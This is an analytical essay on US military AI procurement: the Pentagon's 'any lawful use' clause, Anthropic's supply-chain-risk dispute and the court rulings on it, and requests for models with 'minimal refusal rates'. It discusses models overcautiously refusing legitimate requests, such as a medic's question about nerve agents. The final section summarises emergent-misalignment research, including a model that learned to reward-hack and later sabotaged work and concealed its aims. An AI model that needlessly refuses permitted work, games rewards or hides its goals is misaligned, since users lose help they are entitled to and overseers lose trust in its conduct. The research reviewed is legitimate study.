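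Another argument against such limits is that a less careful company will take over the work. Another company usually does take over, but it is not always worse. Palantir became Maven's main contractor after Google left, and police forces kept buying face recognition from specialist companies. Two of those specialists, Idemia and NEC, had some of the least biased search algorithms in NIST's 2019 tests. The Israeli case is more worrying because the reported destination for the phone calls was Amazon, which had told outsiders very little. The digital rights group EFF had asked Google and Amazon how they were keeping their human rights promises, and complained that neither had given a substantive answer and that Amazon had not acknowledged the request.

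A seller that stays in the market can attach conditions to its product. Amazon, for example, requires law enforcement agencies that use Rekognition for criminal investigations to tell the public, but it leaves the method and content of the announcement to the agency's "reasonable discretion". This rule did not require the FBI to answer when Computer Weekly asked which Rekognition functions it was using.

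## The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause

Sellers can limit how their AI systems are used only as long as customers accept the limits. On January 9, 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his officials to stop accepting such limits from AI companies. His strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language lets the government use a system for anything the law permits, even if the seller's usage policy forbids it.

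### The January 2026 memo

Most of the memo is about speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He ordered officials to measure how much people used each system and how it affected missions, and to base future funding mainly on those figures. A new board could waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

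The clause appears in a passage on "Responsible AI", where Hegseth promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Responsible AI usually refers to practices such as testing a system's reliability and keeping people in charge of it, but the passage mentions neither. Hegseth instead called for models that give "objectively truthful" answers, without ideological "tuning", and have no usage policies limiting lawful military work. According to Defense One (2026), the clause means that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general, not a higher one specific to AI.

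Hegseth also gave officials 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" and made these another main criterion for buying. A benchmark that decides sales can directly influence a model's objective. Hegseth did not define objectivity, so whoever writes the benchmarks will define it.

The clause only changes what the buyer may do with a model. But in the memo, Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He did not specify whether he meant restrictions written in the seller's policy or refusals that the seller has trained into the model.

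### How the type of contract affects a seller's limits

A seller's chance of keeping a limit on how its AI is used depends partly on the kind of contract it signs. Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that ordinary US government contracts follow a common rulebook, which lets the government order changes or end the contract for its own convenience. A contractor that objects usually has to keep working and seek compensation later, after the use it objected to has already happened.

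Prototype agreements, like those the Pentagon signed with four AI companies in July 2025, are exempt from most federal procurement rules and from the law on contract disputes, so the seller has only the limits and remedies it negotiates. A company the Pentagon badly needs can therefore get unusually strong protections, while one that is easy to replace may get none.

A developer's model can also reach the military through another contractor. Anthropic had its own prototype agreement with the Pentagon, but its model Claude ran on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven system. The contract between the two companies may set the rules for that use, so soldiers could be using a model under terms quite different from those its developer negotiated with the government.

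None of these contracts can stop a forbidden use while it is happening. The seller can end the contract, but that also withdraws the model from every other use. In wartime, ending the contract may be impossible. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

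A seller that wants to prevent a use therefore needs some technical control over the model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's later lawsuit, describes how little control the company had. Ordinary Claude's protections were its training, safeguards that could detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity, and a usage policy. Claude Gov, a set of models that national security agencies had used since March 2025, had only limited monitoring. This monitoring gave users' prompts risk scores but could not block anything, and Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the prompts. Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, the company could not change it or switch it off.

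Anthropic had already built a different product for government customers before the dispute began. Its usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that the ordinary version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work. The court does not explain whether this involved retraining, but the CDC got a model to refuse less even without an "any lawful use" clause.

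### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon had been asking for the clause for months before Hegseth's memo. In autumn 2025 it was negotiating with Anthropic over GenAI.mil, a platform meant to offer AI models to three million military and civilian staff. It told the company to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control.

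The company had different reasons for each ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Agencies can lawfully obtain much scattered information about a person, and a model can assemble it far faster than any team of analysts. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Better models might remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but they would increase the worry about surveillance.

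Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. On February 24 he met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them.

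Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of defence work. He also warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without its restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the second implies that the military needs a product the first would treat as too dangerous for it to use.

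Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. He also forbade any company that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even in work unrelated to defence.

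### OpenAI's and Google's agreements

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours. It had been negotiated in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it was "rushed". The company published some of the wording but did not identify the type of contract. According to Tillipman, the published part accepts any lawful use and refers to existing rules for the sensitive cases, including the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and the laws on domestic surveillance. OpenAI said these were the rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not gain new permissions by loosening its own policies. Outsiders cannot check how firmly the contract establishes this without the full text.

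OpenAI and Anthropic named much the same dangers, but their terms differ on who decides what is allowed. Anthropic wanted to be able to forbid legal uses. Under OpenAI's terms, the government's lawyers decide first whether a use is legal, and OpenAI can dispute their decision only afterwards.

The agreement provoked a user boycott of OpenAI, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. By March 2 Altman had announced an amendment stating that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Tillipman doubts that this adds much. The opening words may just defer to the government's reading of the law, and "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that happens as a by-product. For example, if an analyst asks the system to summarize a foreign suspect's contacts,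 the answer may include profiles of several Americans whom nobody set out to monitor.

OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement. This may be the firmer promise, because it depends on who the customer is rather than what it intends.

OpenAI accepted looser contract wording than Anthropic had insisted on, but kept more technical control. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, and that it would operate the filters, classifiers and monitoring around them. It would also be able to update the classifiers, and staff with security clearances would be involved. If this description is accurate, OpenAI could block a forbidden request as it arrived, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov.

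Those tools are useful only if the Pentagon tolerates them. Altman told employees that they did not "get to make operational decisions". He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably Elon Musk's xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

Google signed its classified agreement in April. According to press reports, the company agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. This would give the Pentagon a say over controls that OpenAI had reserved for itself, and let it obtain a more compliant system without Google retraining the model. The reports don't establish that the government has asked for a change or that Google has made one.

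In February Hegseth told Amodei that he had other suppliers, and in May the Pentagon announced agreements with a wider group of companies. Having more suppliers makes the clause more effective even if no court ever enforces it, because an official who dislikes how one model responds can switch to another.

### Whether a model may refuse a lawful request

Tillipman asks whether the clause permitting any lawful use or OpenAI's right to run its safety filters would prevail if the filters blocked a lawful request. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published enough of the contract to settle this.

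The phrase "any lawful use" most naturally describes a permission. A seller that grants it gives up the right to object to a lawful use. The seller doesn't necessarily promise that the product will perform every lawful task. Language models fail at many things, and if each failure were a breach, no company could sign such a contract. On this reading, a seller could accept the clause and still deliver a model that sometimes refuses.

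Other government language, however, may also cover how a model behaves. Tillipman thinks officials could reasonably apply Hegseth's order about "usage policy constraints" to refusals and filters as well as to written terms. The draft clause for civilian agencies is more explicit, because it would ban refusals based on a supplier's "discretionary policies". A model trained to decline lawful surveillance tasks would very probably break that rule, but one that declined by mistake might not, because the supplier had no policy against the request.

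These refusals can be hard to tell apart. Developers do not usually write a separate rule for each request, and a model trained to avoid helping stalkers may also refuse a detective with a warrant. Whether a request is lawful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. Two agencies could send identical requests for everything known about a named American when only one has legal authority.

The stricter wording could encourage a developer to remove safeguards. Suppose officials send a model 10,000 requests, of which 100 are unlawful, and a filter blocks 80 of the unlawful requests but also 1% of the lawful ones, or 99. If the contract penalises only the refusal of lawful requests, the developer commits 99 breaches and gets no credit for blocking the 80 unlawful requests. Removing the filter would eliminate the breaches, so the developer would comply more fully with the contract by supplying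 a system that helps with all 100 unlawful requests instead of 20.

A developer could respond by making the filter more accurate, which would benefit everyone, but switching it off is easier. Officials have also asked more directly for "minimal refusal rates", and a model that almost never refuses would satisfy both demands.

Even if a refusal doesn't breach the clause, the government can end the contract or choose another supplier next time. Developers who expect the government to hold refusals against them therefore have a reason to train models that refuse less.

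### The case for leaving limits to the law

Supporters of the clause argue that elected governments should decide how armed forces use technology. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elects an AI company's managers. When an appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. Companies can also change their limits whenever they like, as Google and OpenAI had done.

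A practical argument for the clause is that commanders need to know before an operation whether a system will work, and a model with its own limits might stop at a critical moment. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. If several suppliers each set their own limits, soldiers would also have to remember which tasks each model allowed.

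As an example, Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's two bans. No military would want to depend on such a call during an attack. But Anthropic seems to have offered the call as a way around its own limits, and the California court found no evidence that the company had sought any other part in military decisions.

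The democratic argument is weaker when the law does not yet address the technology. If Congress has never considered what an AI system can do with millions of lawfully obtained records, "lawful" does not mean that elected representatives have approved it. The executive branch also interprets the law first, often in secret. Mass surveillance deserves particular caution because it gives a government power over the voters who are supposed to hold it to account.

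On autonomous weapons, Anthropic's objection was mainly about reliability. A government's willingness to use such weapons doesn't make a particular model fit to control one. The Pentagon can test models itself, and it tested each version of Claude before approving it. Under Hegseth's memo, however, officials would have only 30 days after a model's public release to deploy it, and they would treat delay as worse than "imperfect alignment".

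The Pentagon could have rejected Anthropic's terms and bought another model without punishing the company, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The lawsuits were about Hegseth's decision to punish Anthropic as well as reject its terms.

### Two court rulings on the designation

Hegseth used two laws to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The first, Section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces, protects sensitive military computer systems from sabotage. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers federal purchases of information technology more broadly. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and it filed both cases on March 9.

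In California, Judge Rita Lin quickly suspended the measures before her, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. The government had based its explanation on a four-page memo by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. The government later withdrew most of this, because Anthropic could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin found that this was no more true of Anthropic than of many other software suppliers, and that openly insisting on contract terms was not sabotage.

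Lin also concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them, and that this violated its right to free speech. She noted that Michael wrote his memo one working day after Hegseth announced the result. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here". It is hard to believe that he saw Anthropic as a likely saboteur at the time. The government admitted that no law allowed Hegseth to ban military contractors from all business with the company.

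On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the result depended on the word "manipulate". FASCSA applies to the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. He also wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

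| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether a hostile motive is necessary | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on August 27 | Lost on September 25 |

The rulings interpret two different laws and, as Katsas said, are compatible. A company can alter how a product works without being an adversary. Both rulings can also take effect together. The government cannot enforce Trump's order to all agencies or Hegseth's wider boycott, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work.

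The courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it had retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public statements, while Katsas found that Anthropic had lost the work because it refused an essential contract term. Both relied on the Pentagon's willingness to keep negotiating. Lin thought this suggested that the security fears were a pretext. The appeals court thought it showed that officials had not been punishing Anthropic for its views, since they had sought its business during years of public advocacy by the company.

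Michael's memo supports both conclusions. In it he complains that Anthropic's terms would restrict the military beyond what the law requires, and that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In November he gave only the terms as the reason. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC that Anthropic did not want to do "the things that we need them to do". His examples were prohibitions on battlefield management and weapons development. Yet RedState reports that Anthropic had allowed weapons development, and by the end of the negotiations only its two bans were in dispute.

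The judges also described Claude's training differently. Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". He feared that a defence system might therefore "fail to engage". The difference was partly one of timing, since Anthropic could not interfere with a model already in use but trained every new one.

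The appeals court had limited evidence that Claude would fail in this way. It cited tasks that Claude had refused for government users and a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. The refusals discussed in the California ruling came from the ordinary model at the CDC, and Anthropic had largely resolved them. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had asked another company about Claude's role in it, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Neither episode involved a weapon that failed, though a defence secretary is entitled to worry that a company that asks such questions might one day act on them.

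For AI developers, the holding about training may be the most important part of the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic, the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under so broad a definition, training a model to obey would also be manipulation. Whether a model was acceptable or a security risk would depend on whether the defence secretary judged its behaviour to be dangerous. National Law Review warns that the ruling could also apply to an ordinary software company that cuts off customers who don't pay.

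Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to stop hostile and deceptive acts. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor could either agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court for a rehearing, including by the full court, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. In early December, the request was still pending and the Pentagon's ban remained in force.

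### The contract's price and the cost of exclusion

On its own, the money from the Pentagon agreement gave Anthropic little reason to change how it trained Claude. The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter. That was less than 2% of Anthropic's $1.4 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025, when it signed the agreement. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was $17 billion, as Fortune reported in November, and the agreement would have supplied about 0.15% of it.

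The designation threatened far more revenue than the contract was worth. Anthropic told the California court that, if the government's measures took full effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Even $2 billion would be ten times the contract's maximum value. These were the company's own estimates, but the government offered no evidence against them. Much of the loss would have come from companies that bought Claude for their own reasons and did not want to risk losing their Pentagon work.

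The remaining ban may also affect more products than its wording covers. It applies to those that contractors use "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review asks whether this includes an accounting or personnel system that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports military work. Some contractors may find it easier to drop Anthropic altogether than to work out which uses are banned.

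It is uncertain how much the threat influenced other sellers. OpenAI and Google both had other reasons to want the work. OpenAI had negotiated most or all of its agreement before Hegseth announced the designation, although the industry already knew about the ultimatum to Anthropic. Google signed two months later, after every supplier had seen what could happen to a company that refused, but it had dropped its own pledge on weapons and surveillance more than a year earlier.

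Anthropic did not give in, and its business kept growing. Lin's orders protected it from the broadest measures, and the appeals court noted that its reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. Most of its customers evidently did not have to choose between Claude and the Pentagon. A start-up that sold mainly to defence contractors would be much more vulnerable, because losing 50–100% of that revenue could put it out of business before any court ruled.

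## Military requests for models that refuse less

An "any lawful use" clause lets the Pentagon ask a model for anything legal, but the model may still refuse. In early 2026, Pentagon officials tried to address this more directly by drafting contract wording under which OpenAI would supply models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept published the wording that September after suing for the contract documents.

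### What the four companies signed

The oldest of the papers are the prototype agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. The Intercept reports that, besides providing access to software, the companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief officials on how current and future models performed, and send engineers and policy staff to tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a simulated crisis. In return, the companies would get test datasets and mission briefings meant to help refine their models. Google also agreed to run seminars on responsible AI and to tell officials how US adversaries were using the technology.

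These terms are evidence of what the parties signed, the second of the four levels, but not of any change to a model. They also gave the companies some influence over the Pentagon, because the companies promised to forecast the risks of their own future models so that the military could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, considers this a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that such forecasts had so far contained little evidence and had emphasised risks that suited the companies, such as an arms race. Officials who rely on a supplier to forecast its model's risks may also rely on it when deciding which refusals to keep.

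Under its amended contract of February 27, 2026, which covers classified networks, OpenAI will place some of its engineers inside the military, including at the commands that run operations, to help people install and use its system. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI counts these engineers among its safeguards because they can see how the military uses the models. The engineers will also be the ones who hear about it when a model refuses an officer's request. Whether they treat such refusals as faults to fix will depend partly on what OpenAI has promised to deliver.

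The amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", but officials blacked out all of it. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section. That is weak evidence about those companies, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

### The disputed definition

A document labelled P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement, required OpenAI to deliver, among other things, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defines mission models as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The readable text gives no figure for the refusal rates and doesn't describe the problem sets or the requests that the models should stop refusing.

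The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. One of them, which both sides signed on February 6, records OpenAI's agreement to a version called P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final contract, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said that this was the signed version.

Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested that the document might be a draft, but he wasn't sure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full explanation but then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

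OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said that the Pentagon had proposed the wording in an earlier draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. He said the company had never agreed to such language. The Pentagon said more narrowly that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That would still be true if an earlier contract had contained the phrase and a later one had replaced it.

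The request is well established, since OpenAI attributes the wording to the Pentagon. It is unclear whether OpenAI signed a contract containing that wording. The signature page and the lawyer's first answer are fairly good evidence that it did. But a draft and a final contract can carry the same version number, and an office that released the wrong file could easily have misinformed its lawyer too. A false denial would also have been a considerable risk for OpenAI, because a single document could expose it. However, it would suit both parties if the document were a draft, and neither had produced the final text when The Intercept published its report.

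The February 27 contract has the same heading about testing and refining mission models, but officials blacked out everything under it. OpenAI therefore agreed to work on special models of some kind. There is no public evidence of what it built or how the models behave.

The next day OpenAI announced that it was not providing "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, and that it would not remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. A model could meet this description and still refuse much less than ChatGPT does. The company's assurances may therefore be compatible with the Pentagon's request, depending on which safeguards OpenAI regards as key.

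### Government versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok

Anthropic provides the clearest public example of a company training a model to refuse a military customer less, although it lost most of its classified work because it would not drop two contractual limits. In June 2025, its announcement *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* introduced models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information". There is some reason for an ordinary model to treat a document marked secret cautiously, because a member of the public who has one may have obtained it illegally, but intelligence analysts use such documents routinely.

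Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began its lawsuit in California, describes a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude" for classified networks. It says Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests about military operations, threat analysis and classified documents. The company built the models using direct feedback from national security agencies.

This example has evidence at three of the levels: customers gave feedback, the developer changed the model, and the model refused less. But Anthropic is the only source for the change in behaviour and has given no refusal rates. In the lawsuit it had a reason to stress how accommodating it had been, although it had said much the same months before the dispute. It also said that the models had gone through the same safety testing as its others, and that it had not trained or tested them for lethal autonomous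 warfare.

Drawing on public and private sources, the commentator thezvi (2026) adds in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov still refused some requests and was not a "helpful-only" model, meaning one trained to help but not to refuse. He also says that classifiers around the model could block requests, but the California court later found that the monitoring could only score requests for risk, and the court's finding is better evidence. OpenAI complained at the time that other companies, which it did not name, had "reduced or removed" their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. By Anthropic's own account, "reduced" fairly describes Claude Gov, but OpenAI was a competitor defending its own deal.

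Google and xAI seem to have changed their systems too. Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that both companies had accepted all lawful uses on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its staff, and had "even removed some model-level restrictions". Albergotti doesn't say whether they retrained the models (Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok) or changed settings around them, and neither company had commented when the report appeared.

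Google's later agreement for classified work suggests that Google could reduce refusals by changing settings rather than the model. *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes the company as saying that the deal gave the Pentagon access to its commercial models and involved no custom work or model development. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works*, citing The Information, reports that Google must adjust safety settings on request. Both accounts can be true if Google loosens a filter and leaves the model unchanged.

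OpenAI took a different approach on GenAI.mil. According to Albergotti, it accepted the clause but offered the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with the standard safeguards, so the model could still refuse some requests. OpenAI announced this on February 9, three days after the disputed signature page. It had spent months considering whether its employees would accept the arrangement. Some employees thought OpenAI should take part so that xAI would not gain an advantage. That kind of competitive pressure could also lead a company to agree to fewer refusals.

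### A benchmark of military refusals

None of these companies has published refusal rates for its military version, so the best available figures are for ordinary models. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, March 2026) reports tests of 31 public models and three military ones on 221 questions. US Army veterans wrote the questions without AI, and the main contributor had served 20 years in the Special Forces. The researchers asked them for realistic, common questions that a model might classify as unsafe.

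The team also had three language models write variations on the veterans' questions and kept the 1,500 that the models rated highest. The table shows refusal rates for a selection of the models.

| Model | Veterans' questions | AI-written variations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 8.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 33.8% | 13.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 45.1% | 29.3% |
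| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 33.0% |
| Command R+ | 80.8% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.2% | 80.5% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 96.7% | 77.4% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 98.2% | 83.5% |

Developers have since replaced many of these models. The veterans chose questions likely to trigger refusals, not routine requests such as shortening an email or explaining a leave policy, so Amazon's Nova 2 Lite would not necessarily have refused soldiers nearly every time they used it. Command R+ refused most of the veterans' questions but fewer than a third of the variations, so a promise of "minimal refusal rates" means very little until the parties agree on a set of questions.

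The differences between models are more informative, because every model was given the same questions. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answered two-thirds of the veterans' questions, more than any other public model. GPT-5.2 answered about 4%. Refusal rates also differed greatly between versions of one model. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the questions when it responded directly and 83.3% when it reasoned first. Developers evidently have a lot of control over refusals, whether or not they intended these results.

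The scoring does not check whether an answer is correct, so a model that confidently invented the range of a weapon would score better than one that declined to guess. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't" and counted replies without them as answers. A judge model then classified the remaining replies as refusals, evasions or admissions that the model lacked the information. FitzGerald and colleagues had tried using the judge alone, but it often labelled full answers as refusals because the dangerous subject triggered its own safety training. Searching for the phrases first solves this problem.

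Another of their test sets has 1,047 questions written by an OpenAI model, some of which have no answer. One is about the vulnerabilities of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment, but doesn't identify the carrier. The researchers recorded admissions of ignorance separately from refusals on safety grounds. The readable part of the Pentagon's definition doesn't make this distinction, so a developer who applied it crudely could penalise a model for admitting that it didn't know.

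All the researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells language models for military use, and the three military models in the test are its own. They released only the questions written by the OpenAI model, so outsiders cannot check whether the veterans' questions were all as legitimate as they say. But they also published results unfavourable to their company. Training an OpenAI model on military subjects to produce EdgeRunner 20B barely changed the share of the veterans' questions it refused, from 97.0% to 96.7%.

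The researchers then sharply reduced that model's refusals. This slightly lowered its average performance on other tasks, but the drop grew considerably as refusals approached zero. They concluded that armed forces need models built for them from an early stage of training. EdgeRunner is in the business of building such models. The researchers would keep other safety training, such as training against harassment, and leave out only the training that stops soldiers from carrying out a mission.

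### When a refusal is the mistake

The argument for fewer refusals is the same whoever sells the model. Soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, and nearly all their work is connected with violence. Suppose a medic asks how a nerve agent affects the body because a patient may have been exposed to it. A model that has learned to avoid discussing chemical weapons might refuse, and the patient could die. A developer who tests only whether a model declines dangerous requests would record the refusal as a success.

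This is another case of the multitask problem, because developers measure a model's caution and neglect its usefulness to a medic. FitzGerald and colleagues measured refusals of legitimate military requests, which ordinary safety tests tend to leave out, and found many. Some reasons for refusing are also weaker on a military network, because the Pentagon knows who its users are and can discipline them, while a public chatbot can't distinguish a bomb disposal officer from a bomber.

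Khlaaf fears that the Pentagon wanted much more than help for medics. She told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". One safeguard that might disappear, according to the outlet, is consumer ChatGPT's refusal to help decide which enemy fighters a drone should strike first. A model that helped with such work would need much looser limits.

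Knowing who the users are does not remove this concern, because an officer with every security clearance can still ask for something unlawful or something the model does badly. A medic can check an answer against training and the patient's condition, but in targeting, somebody may act on a wrong answer within minutes. Centcom's experience with Maven also suggests that busy staff expect software to catch errors it was never designed to catch.

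A single refusal rate counts refusals to the medic and to the strike planner in the same way. A developer could lower it by making the model help only the medic, by making it help both, or by removing every safeguard, which would lower it the most. Khlaaf's interpretation is therefore one of several that fit the published definition. The veterans' benchmark has the same weakness when used alone. Since all its questions are supposed to be legitimate, a model that answered every request, legitimate or not, would get a perfect score.

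A buyer could avoid this by also testing models on requests they should refuse. NIST compares face recognition algorithms at a fixed false match rate, and the Pentagon could similarly require models to refuse, say, 99% of a set of plainly unlawful requests before comparing how many lawful ones they answer. Writing the unlawful set would force officials to decide what they do not want a model to do. Khlaaf might welcome that, because she also objects to companies making decisions about war, including decisions about guardrails, that she considers the duty of states.

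### Whether a special version affects the common model

To make a specialised model such as Claude Gov or an OpenAI mission model, a developer normally copies an existing model and trains the copy further, which leaves the original unchanged. A company can therefore sell a very compliant model to the military without making its public chatbot more compliant. Anthropic appears to separate some of its models in this way. It wrote its constitution, the public document describing how it wants Claude to behave, for its general-access models, and it acknowledges that some specialised models "don't fully fit" the document, without identifying them.

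Looser refusals would spread from a military version to everyone else's only if the company made a further decision. Engineers might add examples from the military version to everyone's training data, or managers might decide that maintaining two sets of refusals was too expensive. The risk may be greater when military and civilian users share the same model. OpenAI kept its usual safeguards by offering ordinary ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, but this gave military users a reason to complain about its refusals. If OpenAI loosened them in response, they would change for everyone.

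There is no public evidence that this has happened. Civilians dislike needless refusals too, so OpenAI could have other reasons to reduce them.

Spillover can also occur within the special version, if training on one kind of task changes how the model behaves on others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant, asked for ordinary code, supplies code with a security flaw and doesn't mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on the same questions. A fuller version of the paper, published in *Nature* in 2026, reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

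Researchers later found the effect in other settings. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it in much smaller models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), reports that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks like those the company uses in real training later sabotaged work and concealed its aims in other situations.

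The same experiments give reasons to doubt that training a model to help with targeting will make it malicious in general. When Betley and colleagues repeated their training with almost the same insecure code, but had the user ask for it for a computer security class, the broad misalignment disappeared. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely stopped the bad behaviour from spreading. The effect seems to depend on whether the examples portray an assistant deceiving or harming the person it works for, and an honest answer to an analyst's legitimate question does neither.

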